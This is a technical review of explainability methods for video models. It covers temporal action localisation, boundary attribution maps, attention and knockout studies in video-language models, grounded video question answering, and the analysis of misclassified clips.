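One way to recover missing parts of an action is to stop the model from relying on the most telling moment. *Hide-and-Seek* (2017) does this by hiding random stretches of each training video. In an example from the longer version, *Hide-and-Seek* (2018), the ordinary model found only a frame in which the javelin is thrown, while the model trained with hidden stretches found the whole action. In another example, the model trained this way extended its detection past the end of a dive. *Step-by-step Erasion, One-by-one Collection* (2018) instead removes the most telling snippets, trains another classifier on what is left, and combines the detections from each round.

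Other remedies try to separate action from context. Liu and colleagues use one stream of features for appearance and another for movement. If a snippet scores high for appearance but low for movement, they treat it as an example of context. Their additions to the baseline raised mAP from 22.4 to 32.0, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. They assume that action involves movement and context doesn't, which may not hold when an action includes a pause.

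Ma and colleagues train a second network to predict whether a snippet will be among those selected for any of the video's labelled classes. A pool helps with only a few classes, while people throwing, jumping and swinging have something in common, so the second network should learn what actions share. Combining its scores with the classifier's reduced context errors by 31% and actionness errors by 16%. Used alone, the second network located actions about as well as the class scores did, although it has no information about which class it is looking for. (The published average for the second network alone, 30.4, is much higher than its results at the individual thresholds allow.)

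These methods produce better start and end times by changing the model or adding another one, so their success doesn't show that the original classifier's narrow map was unfaithful. The classifier may have relied on the release of the javelin, and the new model may rely on more of the throw.

### The gap that remains

Recent methods use the classifier's rough proposals to train a detector. In *Bridge the Gap*, Liu and Liu (2025) give each proposal a curve that is positive inside it and negative just outside, then add up the curves, weighted by confidence. The stretches where the sum is positive become substitute labels. Liu and Liu use these labels to train a detector to predict start and end times, at first ignoring the areas around the edges, where the labels are least reliable.

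Their detector follows the designs of TriDet and ActionFormer, which normally train on labelled times, so comparing it with TriDet gives a fair idea of how much accuracy is lost without those labels. *Learning Action Completeness from Points for Weakly-supervised Temporal Action Localization* (2021) describes a third kind of training, which uses one labelled frame per occurrence of an action. *STAR* (2026) is a recent example. The table gives mAP on THUMOS14, where a proposal counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled action passes the threshold.

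| Labels used in training | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | Average, 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the whole video (Liu and Liu) | 44.1 | 17.1 | 42.7 |
| One frame per action (*STAR*) | 64.3 | 34.6 | 60.6 |
| Start and end of each action (TriDet) | 73.0 | 46.8 | 69.2 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.1, which requires very little overlap, Liu and Liu's detector scores 76.8 and TriDet scores 87.1. At 0.7, Liu and Liu's detector reaches little more than a third of TriDet's score. Class labels are therefore nearly enough to find roughly when an action happens, but not to find its start and end. Labelling one frame in each occurrence of an action closes about two-thirds of the average gap, though it also gives the model the number of occurrences.

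The clip-label result still looks competitive. The best clip-label method compared in *Exploring the Temporal Consistency for Point-Level Weakly-Supervised Temporal Action Localization* (2026) is NoCo, which averages 50.9 over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, one point below Liu and Liu's 51.9. On ActivityNet, another set of long videos, the gap to TriDet is smaller, at 29.0 against 36.8. A typical ActivityNet video has one or two actions that take up most of it, so a model can do fairly well by marking a long stretch.

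### Explaining the start and end directly

These results show that class scores are a poor source of start and end times, but they don't show what a detector uses when it predicts those times well. In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan and colleagues study this by separately explaining each detection's class score, start time and end time.

They start from the detector's input, a sequence of snippet vectors that they call steps. To remove a step, they replace it with the dataset's average vector. They then restore the steps in 32 random orders and average each step's effect, as in Shapley values. A step's effect depends heavily on the order. On THUMOS14, a step contributed 1.14 times the typical amount to the class score when neither neighbour was present, but 0.50 times when both were.

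A contribution to the start or end time is positive if the step moves that boundary later and negative if the step moves it earlier. A positive contribution to the end time therefore lengthens the detected action, while a positive contribution to the start time shortens it.

### A cliff dive in 16 steps

Lan and colleagues illustrate the method with a cliff dive that TriDet detected from 118.1 to 120.7 seconds. They draw the video as 16 steps, numbered 0 to 15, with the dive in steps 7 to 12.

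TriDet analyses the video at several time resolutions. This detection comes from a level where each position covers four steps, and its position is centred between steps 9 and 10. The method orders steps 6 to 13 individually because they are close enough to matter most. It restores the other eight steps together as one context unit, which leaves nine units to order instead of 16.

Restoring nine units one at a time takes little compute, but real windows can contain many more. For wide windows, the method lets the restorations overlap, so one unit starts being restored before the previous one is finished. With the overlap used in the illustration, 35% of the way along the path the first unit is fully restored, the second is 87.5% restored, the third 58% and the fourth 29%, while the rest remain replaced. Using the window and choosing the faster approach for each detection made the maps 4 to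 12 times faster to compute than restoring every step exactly, and no measure of faithfulness changed by more than 1.5 points.

Restoring steps in a random order can create false boundaries. Suppose the first four units restored are the context and steps 9, 11 and 12. Real and replaced steps then meet at four places inside the window, and the detector may respond to any of them as if an action started or ended there. Lan and colleagues therefore group steps into cells that match the detector's time positions, here steps 6 to 9 and 10 to 13. They shuffle the cells and the steps within each cell, but finish one cell before starting the next. If the cell with steps 10 to 13 comes first, the first four units fill it, and real and replaced steps meet only between steps 9 and 10.

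Restoring a whole video from average vectors mostly shows what makes the detector predict this dive at all. To find what determines where the detector places the end of the dive, the method also makes three references that replace only the last sixth, third or half of the dive and keep the rest of the video. For a six-step dive ending at step 12, these references replace step 12, steps 11 and 12, or steps 10 to 12. Applying integrated gradients from each reference to the full video gives a local map of the replaced steps, and the method averages all the values available for each step.

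With invented contributions to the end time, in seconds, the calculation looks like this:

| | Step 8 | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from random orders | −0.12 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Reference without step 12 | – | – | – | +0.40 |
| Reference without steps 11–12 | – | – | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Reference without steps 10–12 | – | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Final value | −0.12 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

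Step 12 does the most to keep the predicted end where it is, while step 8 shifts it earlier. For the start, the references replace steps from the other side of the dive, beginning with step 7. The final values no longer add up to the difference between two predictions, because they combine several references.

### Testing the direction of a shift

Lan and colleagues check such a map with two signed tests, because an unsigned test ignores the direction in which a step moves the boundary. If one step moves the end a second later and another moves it a second earlier, removing either changes the end by the same amount, and removing both may change nothing. The first test restores steps from the most positive to the most negative, then in the reverse order, and measures the average distance between the two resulting boundaries. A random ranking would score zero on average. The second test removes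 blocks of neighbouring steps and correlates each block's total attribution with the signed shift of the boundary.

They applied the tests to about 200 detections per detector on THUMOS14 and about 270 on EPIC-KITCHENS-100. The table gives the correlations from the block test, multiplied by 100:

| Method | TriDet, THUMOS14 | TriDet, EPIC | ActionFormer, THUMOS14 | ActionFormer, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
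| Integrated gradients | 35.6 | 13.6 | 43.4 | −2.4 |
| TIMING | 43.9 | 22.1 | 45.1 | 17.9 |
| Random orders | 38.2 | 16.8 | 46.5 | 1.8 |
| Random orders with cells | 40.9 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 5.8 |
| Cells and boundary references | 44.4 | 34.3 | 49.5 | 25.7 |

The references help most on the kitchen recordings, where ordinary integrated gradients give almost no information about ActionFormer's boundaries. But when the test restores blocks into a mostly replaced video, adding the references lowers TriDet's correlation on THUMOS14 from 49.7 to 47.6.

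The full method's lead over TIMING is less secure than it looks in the table. TIMING computes integrated gradients while keeping random stretches of the video intact, and in short videos it leaves many steps without a score. On detections where TIMING scores at least 90% of the steps, it beats the full method by 1.2 to 2.3 points in three of the four settings on this test. The full method still leads on the signed area and when the test restores blocks.

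Even the best boundary maps are only moderately faithful. On the same kind of test, the class maps reach correlations of 68 to 71.

### When the score falls and the boundary stays

Lan and colleagues next tested whether the evidence for the class also determines where the detector places the boundaries. They took a stretch about a sixth as long as the action, just inside or just outside a predicted boundary, and replaced it with background from another video. They did this for both detectors on THUMOS14, for TriDet on the kitchen recordings, and for TriDet with newer input features.

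Replacing steps just inside a boundary typically lowered the class score by 8% to 10% and moved the boundary inward by 22% to 61% of the replaced length. Replacing steps just outside had smaller effects on both. But the detections whose scores fell most weren't those whose boundaries moved furthest. The table groups the inside replacements by the fall in class score and gives the median inward shift per replaced step:

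| Fall in class score | TriDet, THUMOS14 | TriDet, EPIC | ActionFormer, THUMOS14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2%, or a rise | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2–5% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 5–10% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10% or more | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Boundaries moved about as far when the class score barely changed as when it fell by 10% or more. The exception was TriDet on the kitchen recordings, where the largest drops in score came with the smallest shifts. Across all settings, inside and outside, the rank correlation between the change in score and the outward shift ranged from −0.30 to 0.08.

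Noise alone can't easily explain such weak correlations, because the map made for each effect predicted it. The class map's estimates had correlations of 0.46 to 0.75 with the change in score but only −0.27 to 0.07 with the boundary shift. The special references might have favoured agreement, but a boundary map made without them still had correlations of 0.21 to 0.53 with the shift.

The maps also suggest why. The steps just inside a boundary contribute only about half to two-thirds as much class evidence as they would if it were spread evenly, although they strongly affect where the model places the boundary. In roughly 50% to 70% of cases, class evidence is also still positive one cell beyond the one containing the boundary.

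The study covers only accurate detections, with an IoU of at least 0.7, so it doesn't show why detectors make confident timing errors. Its detectors were also trained on labelled times. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to find where an action ends, so there is even less reason to expect its class evidence to stop there.

### Scoring a classifier's map against labelled times

Temporal localisation is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness for a classifier's map. Suppose a labelled action lasts 16 frames and the prediction depends on four of them. A map that marks exactly those four has an IoU of 0.25 with the label, while a map that marks all 16 has an IoU of 1, despite including 12 frames that didn't affect the prediction. For the same reason, READ's higher scores on COIN's labelled steps can't show that it explains VideoMamba more faithfully than other methods.

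Checking only whether the map's peak falls inside the labelled action is fairer when the evidence is narrow, because the map doesn't have to cover the whole action. But this check still penalises a faithful map when the classifier relies on frames outside the action, such as those showing an empty pool.

Two edits can show whether the labelled times are a reasonable standard for a particular clip. The first replaces the labelled action with footage that doesn't contain it and keeps the surroundings. If the score for "diving" hardly changes, the dive wasn't necessary for the score, and a faithful map may well highlight other frames. The second keeps the dive and replaces the highlighted frames outside it. If the score falls much more than it does after replacing an equal number of other frames outside the dive, the classifier used evidence in the highlighted frames, even though they don't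 match the time of the action.

Anyone who needs an action's start and end times should use a model that predicts them. If that model places the end of a dive at 120.7 seconds, a map explaining that prediction must be computed with the end time as its target, because a map for the label "diving" explains a different output.

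## Attention over frames in models that answer questions about video

A video-language model, unlike a video classifier, writes its answer in words. An image encoder turns each sampled frame into tokens, a small network converts these into the format of word tokens, and a language model processes these tokens and the text as one sequence. The frames usually come first, then the question, then the answer as the model writes it.

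This leaves far more attention weights to choose from. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave four models 32 frames per video in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*. One of them, LLaVA-Video, uses 196 tokens per frame, or 6,272 per video, while the text usually takes fewer than 100. Each word has a separate weight for every video token in every head of every layer, so a model with 28 layers of 28 heads has 784 attention maps of the video for a single word.

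Language models use causal attention, so when the frames come before the question, the question can't affect the frame tokens. Anything specific to the question has to arise when the words of the question or answer attend back to the frames.

### From thousands of weights to one curve

One can get a temporal profile by picking an attention head and a word, then adding up the word's weights within each frame. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (Du, Duan et al., 2026) uses this method on models that are given a sentence describing an event and must state when it starts and ends.

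The choice of word matters a great deal. For "A man is exercising beside a car", the word "A" spread its attention almost evenly over the video, and "man" picked out several people. Only "exercising" and "car" peaked sharply at the labelled moment. Du and colleagues therefore weight each word by exp(−*H*/0.5), where *H* is the entropy of its profile, so that sharper profiles count for more. With invented profiles for two words over four frames, the calculation is:

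| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% |
| "exercising" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 82% |
| Plain average | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 | |
| Entropy-weighted average | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.08 | |

However, a word that put nearly all its weight on frame 1 for no good reason would count for even more than "exercising".

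To compare such choices, Du and colleagues used each profile to crop the video around its peak, then asked the model for the times again whenever its first answer seemed unreliable. The table gives the mean temporal IoU with the labelled moments for Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights, a set of videos with labelled events:

| Profile used for cropping | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None (the model's first answer) | 59.4 |
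| All heads | 57.5 |
| Five random heads | 58.3 |
| Five selected heads, all words equal | 59.8 |
| Five selected heads, last token of the prompt | 61.2 |
| Five selected heads, words weighted by entropy | 61.9 |

Averaging over all heads, which might seem the neutral choice, made the answers worse than using no profile at all.

Attention also differs between layers, although the clearest evidence comes from still images. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the early and final layers of a vision-language model attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. A last-layer map from such a model would look much the same for every question. But depth alone is not a reliable basis for choosing heads. Most of the heads that Du and colleagues selected are in middle or deep layers, but one of the five for another model, MiMo-VL, is in the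 first layer.

### Tokens that draw attention whatever they show

Part of any profile may come from attention sinks, tokens that receive high weight regardless of content. Du and colleagues found one at the start of the video. The attention peak there remained when they replaced every pixel with black and kept the same sentence.

Most other evidence on how these sinks arise comes from still images. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that sinks among image tokens have extreme values in the same internal dimensions as sinks in the underlying language model, which suggests that multimodal models inherit the behaviour from the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the image encoder's sink tokens are not the ones that draw high attention in the language model. Removing the encoder's sinks would not necessarily remove the sinks in a map of the language model's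 attention.

*Tango* (2026) averaged results over 100 video clips and found attention sinks in fixed positions near the corners of the frame, usually on background. The paper traces them to a few tokens that become unusually large when the model adds its position signals.

While sinks at the start of a video create a false peak, sinks in the corners of every frame can hide a real one. Suppose corner tokens take 80% of a word's attention to an 8-frame video, spread evenly over the frames, and the other 20% goes to frame 5. The profile is then 0.30 for frame 5 and 0.10 for each of the others, even though frame 5 gets all the attention that doesn't go to sinks.

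Du and colleagues correct for sinks by comparing the profile $a^+$ of the real video with the profile $a^-$ of the black one. The corrected value for frame *j* is

$$s_j=\max\Bigl(a^+_j\ln\frac{a^+_j}{a^-_j},\;0\Bigr)$$

If the real profile is (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and the black one is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), frame 1 drops to zero and frame 3 becomes the peak at 0.33. On QVHighlights, this correction raised the mean IoU after cropping from 60.4 to 61.9.

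The correction can also remove real evidence. Attention weights must add up to one, and a black video has no content to draw weight away from the sink, so the sink may look stronger there than it is in the real clip. If the event happened in frame 1 and the real profile gave that frame a weight of 0.6, the formula would still set that weight to zero.

### Blocking the paths between frames, question and answer

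Attention knockout tests which connections between tokens matter. It sets the attention scores between two groups of tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so those weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to keep the total at one. If the answer changes, either the model was using that connection or removing it disrupted the computation in some other way.

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) applied it mainly to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model they trained further on video questions. The model received 8 frames of 144 tokens each. They used five tasks from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed so that static scenes reveal little about the answers, and kept only the questions the model had answered correctly.

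Blocking attention between frames in the first half of the layers lowered accuracy on these questions by 18% for the order of two scenes, 20% for the order of actions, 24% for telling an action from its opposite, 45% for the direction of a moving object and 61% for counting moving objects. Some of the difference may come from the number of answer options, because direction and counting questions have four and the others have two, so a disrupted model is less likely to guess them correctly.

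Gou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision, all with about 7 billion parameters, on three general benchmarks. Blocking attention between frames in every layer had very little effect, but blocking attention from the text to the video cut scores to between 48% and 70% of their normal values.

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the benchmarks Gou and colleagues used contain fewer questions that depend on order. A model can also compare frames through words that attend to several of them, even when the frames can't attend to one another.

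The measured effect of blocking attention between frames also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a model guesses on two-option questions and gets half of them right, and blocking flips a random 20% of its answers. Its accuracy over all the questions stays at 50%, because as many wrong answers become right as right ones become wrong. On the questions it originally got right, however, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Kim and colleagues say that keeping only correct answers removes the noise from random guesses, but lucky guesses remain. Chance flips can't fully explain their results, though. When they blocked the same connections in the original image model, its predictions hardly changed on most tasks, so training on video does seem to make the model depend on attention between frames.

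The two studies agree more closely on where the information goes next. Kim and colleagues found that it moves from the video to the question's words in the early and middle layers, then from those words to the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Gou and colleagues found that removing the text's access to the video after the first 60% of layers had little effect on the score.

As a check, Kim and colleagues kept only the connections that seemed to matter, 42% of the total. Accuracy on TVBench was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they kept the same number of connections at random. The connections they removed included all those directly from the last token to the video. A map drawn from that token, an obvious place to start, would therefore show only weights that the model could do without.

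Starting from the question's words makes more sense, but the right words depend on the type of question. For questions about opposite actions or the order of actions or scenes, information went mainly from the video straight to the wording of the correct option. For questions about direction or counting, it went first to the rest of the question, which names the object, and then to the option.

Studies also differ in how many layers they block. Kim and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time, because information can bypass a narrower block through the residual connections. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocks all layers at once, which prevents this but can't show at which layers the information moves.

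### Reversing the frames

If attention between frames carries information about order, the model needs a way to tell which frame came first. The obvious source is the position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether order information comes from these encodings, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and TempCompass, a benchmark about actions, speed, direction and the order of events. The model sampled 8 frames and merged them into 4 time steps.

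In one test, they reversed the video's position numbers and left the frames in order. In the other, they reversed the frames and left the position numbers alone. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points:

| Question format | Position numbers reversed | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Multiple choice | −1.8 | −15.5 |
| Matching a caption | −1.1 | −10.1 |
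| Choosing a written caption | −1.7 | −8.2 |

The model does use position encodings. Removing them from the first layer lowered the probability by up to 60 points, though removing them from any later layer usually changed it by less than 2. The first-layer loss seems to come from the text, since shuffling the question's position numbers there lowered the probability by 16 to 53 points, while shuffling the video's made almost no difference.

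Shi and colleagues argue that the model gets the order of the frames from the causal mask. Tokens in the first time step can attend only to that step, while tokens in the fourth can attend to all four. If a plate is in someone's hand at first and on the table at the end, the last step's tokens can encode that the person put it down. If the frames are reversed, those tokens can encode that the person picked it up.

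Reversing a clip can therefore change the right answer. A model that correctly follows the reversed clip should give the original answer a lower probability, so the second column measures how far the model follows frame order rather than simply damage. The comparison is still informative, because a model that relied on position numbers should have changed its answers in the first test too.

They next let the question's words attend to only one time step, in five layers at a time. On multiple-choice questions, allowing only the first step lowered scores by up to 8 points or slightly more, while allowing only the last usually lowered them by less than 2. To test whether the last step helps because of its own picture or because it accumulates information about the order of events, they repeated the test on reversed clips with yes-or-no questions, where the correct answer flips. If the last step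 had the most useful picture, reversing the clip should have moved the advantage to the first. Attending only to the last step now lowered the probability of the original answer the most, and attending only to the first raised it. This fits the idea that the last step accumulates information from the earlier ones, which now appear in reverse order.

The last time step doesn't hold all the relevant information, however. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.2 points on TempCompass and another benchmark, NExT-QA, when the question's words could attend only to the last time step throughout layers 10 to 20. The experiment used only four time steps, so it can't show whether the last frame has the same role in a video with hundreds.

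### What this means for a frame's weight

As in a video classifier, a frame's tokens may carry information from other frames, but in these models that information seems to collect in the last frame's tokens. A high weight on the last frame may therefore reflect a comparison of all the frames, and the answer may depend on the first frame even if its weight is low.

The same uncertainty applies to the attention of individual words. In one clip shown by Kim and colleagues, "begins" attended to an object at the start and "ends" attended to objects at the end. When they blocked attention between frames, both words attended to the video tokens closest to them in the sequence. This is only one example, but it shows that a word's attention to the right moment can depend on earlier exchanges between frames, which a map of attention from the question to the video leaves out.

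Two edits can help separate the effect of a frame's own content from that of information it has gathered from earlier frames. The first replaces the picture in the highest-weighted frame with a neighbouring frame's picture. The second keeps the picture but blocks that frame's attention to earlier frames. If only the second edit changes the answer, the frame probably matters because of the information it gathered. The separation is imperfect, since a new picture also changes what the frame's tokens draw from earlier frames.

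### Five heads that find the moment

The strongest evidence for attention comes from the heads that Du and colleagues selected. For each head, they blocked attention from the sentence's words to the video and measured how much less accurately the model stated times on 500 labelled clips. For most heads, this made almost no difference. For each model, the team kept the five heads whose blocking reduced accuracy most and used them on every benchmark. The method needs labelled clips but no retraining. With 200 clips instead of 500, it picked the same five heads for Qwen3-VL-8B.

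The selected heads give a time interval without using the times that the model writes. On QVHighlights, the results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Source of the times | IoU of at least 0.3 | IoU of at least 0.7 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model states | 74.1% | 49.1% | 59.4 |
| Attention interval alone | 72.3% | 37.6% | 51.7 |
| Method with cropping | 77.3% | 51.2% | 61.9 |

Attention therefore finds the rough location almost as often as the stated times do, but its boundaries are much less exact, partly because the method deliberately widens the interval to avoid cutting off the event.

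Attention and stated times are different kinds of evidence. Attention is an internal quantity that an analyst later converts into a time interval, using thresholds they choose. A stated time is part of the model's answer, so it can be wrong and needs explaining too. In one clip, a woman organises her earphones from 35 to 38 seconds. The selected heads attended to that moment while the model processed the sentence, but their attention shifted to a similar scene at about 58 to 64 seconds while it generated its answer, and the answer gave those times instead.

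Du and colleagues tested whether this shift causes errors by pushing the heads' attention back towards the first interval while the model wrote its answer, leaving the video unchanged. The mean IoU rose from 59.4 to 60.9. This is better evidence than an attention map that matches the answer, because changing the attention changed the answer. It also shows that attention from the answer's words can matter when the answer is a time, even though Kim and colleagues could block direct attention from the last prompt token to the video in multiple-choice questions.

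In 98% of the QVHighlights clips where the stated times had an IoU below 0.3, the attention interval covered more than 95% of the labelled moment. The interval takes up 57% of the video on average, so some of this coverage is due to its length. A randomly placed interval of that length would still miss many of the moments, which suggests that the heads help locate them. Their advantage over chance is smaller if the interval is wider than average on these clips.

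The method fails when it merges two separate appearances of an object into one interval, or when the labelled moment gets almost no attention. Its success is also limited to finding an event that a sentence describes. Heads selected for that task may not show what the model relies on when it answers why someone did something.

### Does a correct answer come with the right moment?

In grounded video question answering, a model must answer a question and identify the part of the video that supports the answer. The main benchmark, NExT-GQA, dates from 2024. Its test set has 990 videos, averaging about 40 seconds, and 5,553 questions, according to *DiffGround* (2026). One question is why two men are holding their camera, and the answer is that they are recording. NExT-GQA was a response to the finding that models without video input could answer about as well as the best video models.

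The main score, Acc@GQA, counts a response only if the answer is correct and at least half of the predicted segment lies inside the labelled one. The second condition uses intersection over prediction (IoP), which favours short segments. If the label runs from 12 to 30 seconds and the model predicts 10 to 14, the IoP is 0.5 and the prediction meets the condition, although its IoU is only 0.1.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What You Ask is What You Ground*, compared their model, GroundFormer, with earlier systems. The last column here is the score one would expect if finding the right moment had nothing to do with answering correctly, which is the product of the first two percentages:

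| System | Correct answer | Right moment | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NG+, small version (2024) | 60.2% | 25.5% | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| NG+, large version (2024) | 70.8% | 23.7% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| CRA-GQA, large version (2025) | 70.2% | 25.9% | 18.8% | 18.2% |
| GroundFormer (2026) | 61.7% | 33.7% | 21.5% | 20.8% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so for these systems, finding the right moment is almost unrelated to answering correctly. The predicted segment is therefore poor evidence of what the answer is based on.

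One reason is that the older systems barely use the question when they choose a segment. Seo and colleagues found that the segments predicted for different questions about the same video overlapped with an average IoU of 85.7% for NG+ and 88.9% for CRA-GQA, compared with 21.3% for the labelled segments. These systems add the question as a single token alongside the frame tokens and then pool them all, so the frames can easily outweigh the question.

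GroundFormer instead uses the question to change the frame tokens before locating the moment, and takes the segment from the attention used to score the answers. Its overlap is 28.2%, close to the labels' overlap. But its segments still don't follow the questions closely. The correlation between predicted and labelled overlaps across pairs of questions is only 0.12, up from about 0.01 for the older systems.

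Other systems have higher published scores than GroundFormer's 21.5%, which Seo and colleagues describe as a new best. *TOGA* (2025), which writes its answer and the supporting times together, reached 24.6% when its free-form answers were matched to the listed options and 21.4% when a language model judged them. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter system that searches for relevant objects step by step, reached 32.1%.

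Even a perfect score would show only that the answer and the segment are both right. A model could answer from the scene or general knowledge and find a suitable moment separately. Removing the labelled segment, as *Moment-Video* did for brief events, would test whether the answer depends on it.

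## What misclassified clips reveal about an explanation

A misclassified clip is a demanding test of an explanation because the explanation has to show why the model ranked a wrong class above the right one. Knab and colleagues published four such clips, one from each of their datasets, and gave a reason for each error. All four were misclassified by versions of MoTIF that use the ViT-L/14 encoder.

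| Error | Main concepts | Attention map | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat" instead of "throw" | "Eat" | Early windows attend to early windows | The model fixed on the moment when the apple is visible and eaten |
| "Basketball" confused with "basketball dunk" | "Basketball", "scoreboard" | "Scoreboard" is uniform | The scoreboard is always there, and the concepts can't separate the classes |
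| "Tearing something just a little bit" instead of "into two pieces" | "Crumple", with the paper | "Crumple" is strongest in late windows and diffuse elsewhere | Diffuse attention captures the general action but not the fine distinction |
| Fried egg confused with scrambled egg | Concepts for cooking eggs | "Grill" is broad and diffuse | Persistent, unspecific attention captures egg cooking but not the kind |

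Each reason is an inference from how a map looks to what caused the error. An attention map alone can't support that inference, because MoTIF's map for "grill" is the same whether one asks about fried eggs or scrambled eggs.

### The apple and the torn paper

The reason given for the apple clip may well be right. If the bite drove the prediction, the map is faithful to the model, and the moment it highlights is wrong only when judged against the label. The character does eat the apple, so "eat" is a true description of the clip.

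MoTIF's design suggests a more specific cause. Its class weights on HMDB51 can't be negative, so evidence of a throw can't count against "eat". The strongest windows also largely determine each class's score. The prediction may therefore depend on whether the bite looks more like eating than the release looks like throwing. The window scores for the two classes would show whether it did, but the attention map doesn't include them.

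Replacing the windows that show the bite would test the published reason. There are three possible results:

- The prediction changes to "throw", which would mean that the bite had kept "throw" from winning.
- The prediction stays "eat", perhaps because the apple is still in the man's hand. The bite was then not necessary for the error.
- The prediction changes to some other class. The bite then mattered for "eat", but the model had too little evidence for "throw" anyway.

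A similar result came from a clip of someone shooting a bow, which MoTIF had classified correctly. When Knab and colleagues set the concept "bow" to zero, the prediction changed to "run". When they removed the four windows in which the person handles the bow, it changed to "talk". Both edits show that the prediction depended on the bow, but neither explains why "shoot bow" had scored higher than one particular alternative.

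The reason Knab and colleagues give for the tearing clip is harder to accept, because it doesn't fit the map. They call the attention diffuse, yet they also report that it is strongest in the later windows. A viewer can see at the end of the clip whether the paper is in two pieces, so the attention seems to be strongest at the right moment.

The fault may lie in the concept scores instead. ViT-L/14 receives one randomly chosen frame from each window, and neither "crumple" nor "paper" distinguishes a small tear from a complete one. This explanation is more plausible given that MoTIF's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 44.8% when Knab and colleagues fine-tuned a different encoder on SSv2. The time-averaged concept model, which has no temporal attention, gained slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.5%. Better scores can therefore correct many errors without temporal attention.

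A quick check would be to sample another frame from each of the last windows and run the clip again. Knab and colleagues resampled the frames and retrained MoTIF five times on HMDB51 and Breakfast, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 1.1 points. They didn't do this on SSv2, and average accuracy can stay stable even when the predictions for many individual clips change.

It also matters how unusual an error is. With ViT-L/14, MoTIF classifies 94.8% of UCF101 clips correctly but only 25.8% of SSv2 clips. The basketball confusion is an exception that might have a specific cause, while errors on SSv2 are normal.

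### Evidence that both classes share

The flat maps for "scoreboard" and "grill" suggest, at best, that each concept was present throughout the clip. But a scoreboard is there during a dunk as much as during the rest of the game, so its presence doesn't explain why one class scored higher than the other. Explaining that requires knowing how much each concept contributed to the difference between the two scores.

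MoTIF's formulas make this easy to calculate. For a predicted class *k* and a contrast class *m*, the difference is

$$\hat\ell_k-\hat\ell_m=\sum_c\bigl(\bar C^{(k)}_c-\bar C^{(m)}_c\bigr)+(b_k-b_m)+\tau\,(H_k-H_m)$$

where $\bar C^{(k)}_c$ is the contribution of concept *c* to class *k*, averaged over time with that class's window weights, *b* is the constant for each class, and *H* is the entropy of the window weights.

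Take an invented clip with two windows. A player dribbles, then leaps at the basket. MoTIF predicts "basketball", and the label is "basketball dunk". The activations and class weights are:

| Concept | First window | Second window | Weight for "basketball" | Weight for "basketball dunk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scoreboard" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dribble" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Jump" | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

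With constants of zero and a temperature of 1, the scores break down as follows:

| | "Basketball" | "Basketball dunk" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scoreboard" | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| "Dribble" | 1.96 | 0.52 | +1.44 |
| "Jump" | 0.37 | 1.66 | −1.29 |
| Entropy of the window weights | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Pooled score | 5.91 | 5.76 | +0.15 |

"Scoreboard" is the largest contribution to either class, but it adds 3 to both scores, so setting it to zero would not change the prediction. The error comes from "dribble", which narrowly outweighs "jump".

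A concept that is present throughout a clip can still decide between two classes. If "scoreboard" had a weight of 1.1 for "basketball" and 1 for "basketball dunk", it would add 0.30 to the difference between the classes, twice the original margin. But its attention map would be just as flat, so the map can't show whether the concept favors one class.

The explanation for the egg clip may also be missing the evidence that distinguishes the two dishes. Stirring might separate scrambled eggs from fried ones, but a list of active concepts doesn't show whether "stir" was absent from the vocabulary, scored too low when the cook stirred the eggs, had similar class weights for both dishes, or was outweighed in pooling by the many windows without stirring. Someone with access to the model could check each possibility, since MoTIF stores the vocabulary, scores and weights separately.

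*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which discusses maps for still images, sorts the questions that a map can answer by their reference frame and granularity, and warns that users may misread a map if it answers a different question from theirs. In the egg clip, the map helps with the coarse question of why the model recognised an egg dish, but the error concerns the finer question of which egg dish it was.

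### The same map in a success and a failure

Knab and colleagues attribute the error in the egg clip to a diffuse map, but they found a similar map in the kayaking clip, which MoTIF classified correctly. Diffuse maps don't explain the errors unless they are more common in misclassified clips than in correctly classified ones. Small concept scores alone can flatten a map, so diffuse maps may be common in both groups.

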